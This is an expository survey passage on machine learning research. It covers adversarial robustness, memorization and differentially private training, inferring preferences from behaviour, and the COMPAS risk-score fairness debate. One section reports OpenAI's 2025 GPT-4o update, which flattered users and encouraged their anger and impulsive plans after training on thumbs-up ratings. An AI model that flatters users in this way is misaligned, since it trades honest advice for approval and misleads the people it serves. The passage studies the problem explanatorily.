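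Part of the remaining robust error therefore comes from the benchmark, because a network that classified these images as people do would also be marked wrong. But the 727 invalid images account for only 28 percent of the leading network's errors. Most of the other images it misclassified were still recognizable, so the network was well short of human performance.

### Beyond CIFAR-10

On ImageNet, RobustBench allows changes of only 4/255. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has 78.8 percent standard accuracy and 62.1 percent robust accuracy. It uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower its robust accuracy. The average gap in accuracy between robust ImageNet models and the best ordinary model of the time also shrank, from 25 points in 2019 to under 14 in 2024. Huang and colleagues have since improved both standard and robust accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by training classifiers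 to imitate an image generator's internal representations.

Bunzel found that adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, compared with similar ordinary networks. The two datasets have the same number of training photographs, but CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories instead of ten, so each category has a tenth as many examples. This shortage of data would explain the larger loss, though the finer distinctions between categories may also depend more on fragile features.

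Accuracy also falls as the permitted changes get larger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that, with a fast form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 76 to 32 percent and standard accuracy from 89 to 71 percent as the bound rose from 2/255 to 12/255. Slower training would probably do better at each bound, but the success at 8/255 is little evidence of robustness to larger changes.

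*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that models that process both images and text can become much more robust when given extra computation while answering, if training has prepared them to use it. Improving performance on ordinary inputs was not enough to improve performance on adversarial ones.

Scale also helped with spam recognition, a simple text task. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training a text classifier needed to keep a strong attack's success rate below 10 percent. A classifier ten times larger needed about four times as much computation for this, so adversarial training took less computation relative to the classifier's original training. Classifiers trained against a weaker attack did not reach the target at any size.

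Bartoldson and colleagues at a US government laboratory warned in 2024 that the lack of a strong defence even for CIFAR-10 suggests it may be impractical or even impossible to make large general-purpose models, including language models, resistant to manipulated inputs.

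## Training experiments on memorization and the cost of preventing it

Feldman's long-tail theorem implies that a learner must memorize rare examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, but only if rare types make up enough of the data. Researchers can test this by measuring what ordinary models memorize and how much that improves their accuracy, or by training models that cannot memorize single records and measuring how much less accurate they are.

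### Memorized photographs

Applying Feldman's definition of memorization directly to 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 percent of the images, and used the same networks to estimate memorization for every image. Each image was left out of training for about 30 percent of the networks. Its memorization score is the gap in accuracy on that image between the networks trained on it and those that were not, so a score of 0.3 means a gap of 30 percentage points.

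On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 36 percent had a score above 0.25. The images with the highest scores were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32 percent from ImageNet and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorized images were therefore more useful than average, even though some had wrong labels. But this comparison does not show that memorization made them useful, since a network can also learn general patterns from an unusual picture.

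If a memorized image is the only training example of a rare type, it should help the model label the few test images of that type and little else. In a second, more specific test, Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class in which training on the first image raised the chance of labelling the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

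| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Share of all test images | Test images that only one training image helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.3% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.9% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.9% | 1,298 |

They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which were at most 2 percent of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72 to 45 percent, and this drop accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The removed images had helped almost exclusively with the test images they were paired with, as the theory predicts.

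In most pairs the two images looked alike. When the effect exceeded 40 points, they were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, so part of the benefit of memorization comes from how people assembled the datasets. The effect was smaller in more than 80 percent of the pairs, and most of those showed similar subjects from different sets of photographs.

Zhou and colleagues instead changed how much a network memorized and left the rare examples in the training data. Their networks had to predict a sum from three images of handwritten characters, some of which belonged to classes that appeared only once in training. Networks that memorized the training data and processed each image separately could handle new combinations of two characters from these classes. When a strong penalty on large weights kept networks from memorizing, they did significantly worse.

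### The uneven cost of private training

Differentially private training limits the influence of every record, so the accuracy lost by using it is a measure of how much memorization helps. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed that some classes lose more accuracy than others. They reduced the number of eights in MNIST's training data to 500 and left about 6,000 examples of each other digit. An ordinary network correctly classified 97 percent of eights and 99 percent of twos. With DP-SGD, the standard private training method, those figures fell to 77 percent and 98 percent.

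Each of DP-SGD's two steps, clipping and adding noise, did much less harm alone, lowering accuracy on eights only to 93 percent. A batch of 256 images contained two or three eights, and after clipping, their combined effect was too small to stand out from the noise. Longer training did not close the gap. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rarer groups of species. Group size was not the only factor, since the private model still did well on reptiles, a relatively small class.

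The long-tail theorem does not imply a loss as large as the 20 points on eights. With ten equally likely labels, its limit on private learners disappears once ε reaches about 2.3, and this network had an ε of 6.2. The network also trained on 500 examples of the rare digit rather than one. Most or all of the loss therefore came from the training method, and a better private method might avoid it.

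### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model. Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*, described it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so including one sequence in the training data can make any result at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), compares the model's scores with those of a non-private Google model of the same size and of GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019.

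| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer training recipe also contributes to the gap.

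*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) included a closer comparison, between VaultGemma and a non-private model about twice its size that Google had trained on the same mixture of data. Each model wrote encyclopedia articles from their titles, and an automated checker compared the claims with Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3 percent for the non-private model. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although OpenAI trained it before Wikipedia had articles on these topics. The checker was imperfect, but human raters also found more errors from a private model in a related experiment.

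Facts that appear only once are especially hard for a private model to learn. Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely answers, so a random guess is right 0.1 percent of the time. If the correct answer appears in a single training sequence, a model with VaultGemma's guarantee can be right at most 0.74 percent of the time. If it appears in two sequences, the limit rises to about 5.5 percent, and with four the guarantee no longer sets a limit.

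In practice, private models need far more repetition to learn a fact. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts in 15 passes through the data. When trained without noise, it learned facts that occurred once per pass. When trained with enough noise to give an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that occurred 60 times per pass. Here too, the method lost much more than the theorem requires.

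More computing power reduces a private model's loss only up to a point. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained private models with up to 778 million parameters to predict the best use of a computing budget. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, improvement nearly stopped at around 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. For 10²² operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. Larger batches help because they spread the noise over more examples, and VaultGemma was trained with batches of about 518,000 sequences.

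Beyond that point, a designer needs more people's data or a weaker guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people and 10²³ operations, with an ε of about 10. These estimates show that training with DP-SGD requires more data and computation and reduces accuracy, though a better method could change them.

In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable word-for-word memorization. When Google's team gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never produced the next 50, even approximately. All the non-private Gemma models reproduced some passages. The formal guarantee is weaker for repeated text because it treats each copy as a separate record. The team had included some documents up to seven times, and for a passage with seven copies, the permitted factor grows from 7.4 to more than a million.

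Google has also worked on private fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to new data while protecting that data. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, describes how companies can do this with their own data using the software behind VaultGemma. The privacy guarantee does not cover anything the model memorized before fine-tuning.

### How much a language model can store

A model's size also limits how much it can memorize. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by training small language models on random strings of tokens, which a model can predict better than chance only by storing them. The researchers calculated how much information a model had stored from how much it could compress the strings. As they added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the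 numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the model and how it is measured. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and found about 0.8 bits. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in both this experiment and the one by Morris and colleagues.

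Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text. They counted as memorized only the information about particular passages that a stronger reference model could not supply. Models stored datasets that were small enough to fit within their capacity. Once the data exceeded that capacity, the model stored less about each passage and began to predict new text better. One possible explanation is that a full model can improve only by using patterns that many passages share.

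At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens could store only about 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot memorize most of its training text. This is compatible with the long-tail theorem, because the limit applies to the total amount memorized and a model can use much of its capacity for rare passages.

### Reducing word-for-word recall

Some methods greatly reduce the copying of training text with little loss in performance. The simplest is to remove duplicates from the training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 61,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original collection and on versions without duplicates. When a model trained for one pass on the original data generated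 text without a prompt, 1.9 percent of the tokens belonged to long passages copied from its training data. Removing duplicates lowered this to between 0.1 and 0.2 percent, and the models predicted new text at least as well overall.

Deduplication greatly reduces memorization because the rate at which a model reproduces a passage rises faster than the number of copies in its training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reports that models very rarely reproduce a passage that occurs only once. But near-duplicates are hard to find in huge collections, and *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that missed copies explain some of the memorization that remains. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that coarse deduplication reduced extractable text only slightly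 in the Pythia models.

Another method, the goldfish loss, leaves some tokens out of the training objective. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) typically left out one token in four. The model still reads these tokens as context but is never trained to predict them at that point in the passage. A rule based on the preceding 13 tokens selects which ones to leave out, so the same tokens are left out of the objective for every exact copy of the passage.

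Small gaps in memorization are enough to prevent long copies. A model that predicts each token of a memorized passage with probability 0.999 reproduces 256 tokens in a row 77 percent of the time. If it has to guess every third token, and each guess is right 95 percent of the time, it reproduces all 256 only 1 percent of the time.

Hans and colleagues tested the goldfish loss by training a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 Wikipedia articles, repeated 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss. In a more realistic experiment with a smaller model, the goldfish loss did not systematically lower benchmark scores. However, the model had to process about a third more text to predict new text as well as it did with ordinary training.

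Later tests on larger models showed similar reductions. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters reproduced most test passages almost perfectly after seeing them 128 times, but its output overlapped little with the passages when it was trained with the goldfish loss. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied the method to models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and exact recall fell to about the same level as for articles left out of the additional training data.

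These results are consistent with the long-tail theorem, which concerns the influence of rare examples on a model's predictions. Deduplication removes extra copies but leaves one, so a passage that was already unique has the same influence as before. The goldfish loss still trains the model on most of each passage. Hans and colleagues confirmed that the influence remained by testing whether an attacker could tell which Wikipedia documents a model had trained on. The better of two attacks identified more than 60 percent of the training documents while wrongly flagging one in a thousand others.

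The goldfish loss may still reduce accuracy slightly in the way the theorem predicts. If a fact appears once and depends on a single token, the method has a one in four chance of leaving out that token, and the model then cannot learn the fact from that passage. General benchmarks could easily miss these gaps in knowledge, because each would affect only questions about one rare fact.

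## Studies of systems that infer preferences from choices

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes. If this matters in practice, programs that infer preferences from behaviour should sometimes predict the behaviour well but get the preferences wrong. Researchers have looked for such errors in simulations, in experiments with volunteers and on social media platforms. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the simulated person's preferences and can therefore check whether the program inferred them correctly.

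### Learning a person's mistakes from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a program could learn people's biases instead of assuming them. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version that chose with some randomness, making twelve in all.

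The researchers used a neural network to infer the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. They then planned perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward the plans earned. The table gives averages over the twelve types.

| How the program modelled the planner | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that it was perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed the noisy-choice rule | 79.7% |
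| Learned it, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The program with no starting assumption earned almost no reward, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72 percent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from a perfect planner. The theorem describes this failure, which anyone who did not know the true rewards would have missed because the predictions were good.

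Learning the planner also reduced performance, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the simulated person was perfect, an exact planning program that assumed perfection earned 98.1 percent, about ten points more than the networks. But the same program earned only 8.7 percent when the person's choices were noisy. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known biases.

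Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, kept the noisy-choice rule and measured its parameter b, which describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. They gave people a known goal, estimated b from how well they pursued it, and used that estimate to interpret later choices. In simulations, overestimating b did the most harm. If a program thinks someone is equally likely to prefer A by one unit or B by one unit, and then sees them choose B once, the odds that they prefer B become e^b to 1. With b = 0.1 that is about 1.1 to 1, but with b = 10 it is about 22,000 to 1. If the choice was a mistake, the program with b = 10 is now almost certain of the wrong preference. Underestimating b does less damage because the program stays uncertain for longer.

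A fitted b also reduced errors when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the best moment of an experience. It did not help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A program that knew the exact bias often did much better. With very strong optimism or short-sightedness, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, even with unlimited data.

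Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals, using deliberately awkward controls for the demonstrations. Fitting b improved what the program inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people rarely made mistakes. The study shows that the method can work with real people, but seven participants are too few to estimate how much it helps.

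### Mistaken beliefs about the environment

A program that infers an optimist's preferences from choices can get them wrong if it assumes the optimist knows the true odds. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether beliefs about the environment affect the feedback that real people give. Their 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped plan routes past dangerous holes for a character who wanted a cookie. The researchers randomly told each participant either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the edges. Everyone had the same goal. Nobody saw the character move, so participants could not learn from the results whether what they had been told was true.

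Participants rated the danger of walking along an edge, then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, correcting a route, and placing obstacles to make the character stop and plan again. Being told that the ground was stable lowered perceived danger by 1.33 standard deviations among participants who had seen pictures of grassy ground, and by 0.92 among those who had seen ice. In both groups, the feedback shifted towards the direct routes by about one standard deviation in total. The measured change in belief accounted for 0.59 of this shift in the grass group and 0.33 in the ice group. The rest may include a tendency to do what the instructions seemed to call for.

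The effect did not differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would not avoid it. Shaheen and colleagues did not train a program on the feedback, but their model of the game shows what could go wrong. A player loses 100 points for falling into a hole, and on slippery ground each step beside a hole carries a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it. Someone who believes the ground is slippery expects to lose about 33 points for each such step and will accept a long detour. If a program is built with the information that the ground is stable and the assumption that the person knows this, it can only attribute the detour to carelessness or to a dislike of squares near holes. If it infers dislike, it will take long routes unnecessarily.

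The instructions in this experiment were blunt. Misunderstandings outside the laboratory are usually subtler, and they may be harder to notice because nobody has a record of what each person was told.

### Two selves and one record of behaviour

Social media platforms infer preferences on a much larger scale, choosing posts and videos largely by predicting what people will click on, reply to or keep watching. Yet many users regret the time they spend there. One explanation is that platforms earn money from attention and would maximize it whatever users wanted. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) showed that users could also regret their time on a platform designed only to make them happy.

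In their model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gains v from each item while still interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest it would like to leave, but with probability p each item draws the impulsive self into the next one. The reflective self gains v − W per item in the first phase and loses W per item in the second. The averages for a visit are

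benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Suppose v = 6 and W = 1. Sessions average 11 items on a feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, and also on a feed with q = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so a platform couldn't tell the two feeds apart from session lengths alone, however many sessions it recorded. Yet a visit is worth 49 points to the reflective self with the first feed and only 1 point with the second.

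If the platform makes the second feed more compulsive, sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.91. Beyond that point, the reflective self expects to lose from a visit and stays away. A platform that tracked only session length would see it rise steadily, and then users would suddenly quit.

A platform can use other records to distinguish the two feeds. If it inserts a break, people who are still interested carry on, while many who are merely hooked leave, so sessions shorten more on the second feed. If visitor numbers fall while sessions lengthen, that also suggests compulsion. Platforms can survey users too, although surveys produce far less data than clicks.

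Users can also try to correct the platform themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, modelled a user as a reflective self that decides whether to start an item and an impulsive self that decides how long to continue. Suppose someone wants calm music while working, but they listen to a favourite singer for 30 minutes at a time and to calm music for only 10. If the algorithm maximizes listening time, they have to refuse the singer more than two times in three before it will favour calm music. This is worthwhile only for people who plan far enough ahead. Shirali proved that a small, deliberate effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to plan, because it gives the algorithm a signal that the impulsive self does not control.

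### What people engaged with and what they said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users saw these posts in random order and said of each whether they wanted to see posts like it.

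Users rated the posts chosen by the ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent posts, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political posts expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger, and its posts left users feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking was therefore an improvement when judged by time spent, but barely one when judged by users' ratings, which were lower for its political posts.

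These differences are modest, and the small positive one suggests that engagement carries some information about what people want. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to consider every post instead of scrolling past some.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's posts by the user's own answers. The posts selected this way were less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. A platform that followed users' stated wishes might therefore show some of them fewer opposing views. Whether that is a failure depends on what the platform owes its users, which can't be determined from clicks or surveys.

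Publishers' behaviour can also mislead someone who infers readers' preferences from their choices. In *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2021) combined Facebook engagement data for 1,000 headlines with 20,000 ratings of how accurate the headlines seemed. Headlines that seemed more accurate received more engagement on 20 mainstream sites but less on 20 misinformation sites. Someone who treated engagement as preference would conclude that readers of the misinformation sites wanted falsehoods.

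In separate surveys, however, people strongly preferred to click on and share news that seemed accurate. This was true even of 119 Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites. The researchers explain the contrast with a model in which a publisher attracts readers with true stories and publishes more false ones as engagement rises. Readers who pay too little attention can then engage more with false stories while still preferring true ones. Another possible explanation is that the two kinds of site have readers with different tastes. The correlations cannot rule this out, and the survey of 119 people is only modest evidence against it.

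### Assistants that learn from ratings

Developers of AI assistants also learn from choices. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the preferred ones. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual assumption about how people choose, the noisy-choice rule with b fixed at 1.

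On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In the post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

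A user might give a flattering answer a thumbs-up because they want praise, or because they want good advice and mistake agreement for it. OpenAI could not tell which from users' ratings, or from a trial that measured whether people liked the model. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to correct biased ratings by giving each comparison its own b. An AI judge estimates the probability that the preferred answer reflects a known cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. If the probability is high, b falls towards zero and the comparison has little influence on the reward model.

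They tested this on questions designed to provoke such biases, with simulated ratings that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Under the standard rule, a three-to-one majority gives the biased answer a reward higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. More ratings of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. Standard training reduced the model's share of right answers from 42.4 percent to 1.8 percent. With the adjusted b, the model was right 67.6 percent of the time.

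The gain depended on how well the judge recognized each kind of bias. Compared with standard training, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognized more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds on which the judge did little better than chance. The questions also had agreed correct answers, which many requests to an assistant lack. A judge can recognize the gambler's fallacy from the rules of probability, but no such rule establishes whether someone who asks for reassurance would be better served by criticism.

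### Would better data solve the problem?

All of these failures could be ordinary measurement errors. Shaheen and colleagues' participants would have given different feedback if they had known the truth about the ground, and a company can add a test for flattery. On this view, researchers need better instruments and do not need an impossibility theorem.

New kinds of data helped in several of the studies, but more of the same data would not have helped in the clearest cases. Session lengths cannot distinguish the two feeds in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and unlimited demonstrations did not identify the rewards of the most biased simulated people in Ghosal and colleagues' study. An engineer can check a faulty thermometer against a reliable one, but someone comparing what Twitter users click on with what they say they want has to decide which to trust, and each remedy makes that decision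 by assumption.

| Remedy | Added assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a perfect planner (Shah and colleagues) | People mostly do what gets them what they want | Simulation |
| Measure b on a set task (Ghosal and colleagues) | People pursue an assigned goal about as reliably as their own | Simulation and seven people |
| Watch return visits or insert breaks (Kleinberg and colleagues) | The self that decides to visit or leave is the one to serve | Theory |
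| Rank by survey answers (Milli and colleagues) | Answers are sincere and express considered wishes | Re-ranking of posts from 806 users |
| Offer a "show me less" button (Shirali) | Deliberate signals count for more than viewing time | Theory |
| Discount suspect ratings (Horter and colleagues) | The judge can tell a mistake from a preference | Simulated ratings |

Most of these assumptions are reasonable, but they can fail for particular users. Someone may open an app every morning out of habit, and then return visits are no better evidence of their preferences than viewing time. Someone may also answer a survey as the person they would like to be. The designer can check one assumption against another, for example by asking habitual visitors whether they are glad they came, but must then trust their answers.

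## COMPAS and other risk scores in use

In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail in 2013 and 2014 answered a questionnaire for COMPAS, a program that Northpointe (now equivant) sold to criminal justice agencies. COMPAS gave each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of committing another crime. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 ProPublica argued in *Machine Bias* that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe denied this, relying on the same figures as ProPublica.

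### Two readings of one table

ProPublica obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to arrest records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any new arrest within two years as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and other minor matters. It treated a medium or high rating as a sign that the defendant was at risk of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
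|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 (51.4%) | 966 (39.4%) |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Rated low, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| New arrest, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

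ProPublica emphasized the third and fourth rows. Northpointe emphasized the last row, which shows that a flag was about equally reliable in both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, supported the company's position with a slightly smaller sample. Among defendants rated low, 29 percent of those who were white and 35 percent of those who were Black had a new arrest. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium ratings, and 73 and 75 percent for high ones. COMPAS was therefore roughly calibrated, though Black defendants had a somewhat higher arrest rate at each rating.

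ProPublica replied that Northpointe had taken the point of view of judges, who want to know how far to trust a rating. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad rating anyway, and in Broward County that chance depended heavily on race.

### How much of the gap comes from base rates

Chouldechova's identity makes the false positive rate the product of three factors, which the published counts determine.

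| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new arrest, p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| Wrong flags per correct flag, (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Share of reoffenders caught, 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| False positive rate (product) | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

If COMPAS had been as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones, and had caught the same share of reoffenders, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 38 percent. That is 15 points above the white rate, compared with an actual gap of 21 points. If white defendants are instead given the Black group's figures for reliability and share of reoffenders caught, the gap is 17 points. By this calculation, the difference in reoffending base rates accounts for about 70 to 80 percent of the disparity.

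The rest arises because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. A single cut-off will usually flag a larger share of both reoffenders and non-reoffenders in a group with higher scores, so this difference does not show a separate bias.

The base rates were too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of records only if they had no new arrest. This left 998 extra reoffenders in a dataset that many researchers used to test fairness methods. Without them, the base rates fall to 43 percent for Black and 30 percent for white defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 55 and 49 percent. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest. On the corrected counts, the ratio of the odds rises to 1.73, and base rates account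 for 80 to 88 percent of the gap.

Northpointe could have chosen to equalize error rates instead. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported in December 2016 that Chouldechova had reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups. This raised the reliability of a flag to 69 percent for Black defendants and left it at 59 percent for white defendants. By a rough estimate from the identity, if the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the white rate, about 380 fewer of them would get a wrong flag, and about 430 more reoffenders would get a low rating. The article's headline is therefore too strong, because unequal error rates were inevitable only for a tool that kept its flags equally reliable for both groups. Broward County told ProPublica that it had changed nothing.

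### Objections to the analysis

Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, whereas ProPublica tested it on people awaiting trial. ProPublica had followed the county's own practice, so this is at least as much a criticism of the county. Flores and colleagues also objected to grouping medium ratings with high ones. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that, according to the company's user guide, both ratings attract supervisors' attention. It added that the disparity grew when it counted only high ratings. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be rated high.

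In the same response, ProPublica wrongly concluded that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. It based this on the finding that a flag multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 2.2 for white defendants and by 1.6 for Black defendants. But the Black group started from higher odds, and ProPublica's own table gives reoffending rates of 59 percent for flagged white defendants and 63 percent for flagged Black defendants.

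A more serious problem for both sides is that police records show arrests, and some people who commit crimes never get caught. Cathy O'Neil argued in *recidivism risk algorithms are inherently discriminatory* (mathbabe, 2017) that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods makes Black people more likely to be arrested for a given crime. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police arrest 80 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40 and 30 percent, and a score calibrated to these records will rate the first group as riskier even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

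In that example the theorem still applies to predictions of arrest, but predicting crime itself would involve no conflict, because the true base rates are equal. Nobody can tell from the Broward data how close the county was to this situation. Flores and colleagues accept that differences in arrest rates reflect the criminal justice system as well as defendants' behaviour, but they do not regard this as bias in the score. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but a judge who wants to know about future crimes still cannot be sure that defendants with the same score are equally dangerous.

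### How well COMPAS predicted

The fairness conflict shrinks as predictions improve, but COMPAS predicted poorly. On Barenstein's corrected data, 65.8 percent of its predictions were right, counting both flags and low ratings. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 63.8 percent of the time, though it would not help decide whom to release.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online, who each read 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants and guessed who would reoffend. Their guesses were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, and were about as fair. A simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS, which Dressel and Farid described as having 137 features. The company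 equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. This weakens the contrast between two features and 137, but it does not explain why a commercial product barely beat the simple formula.

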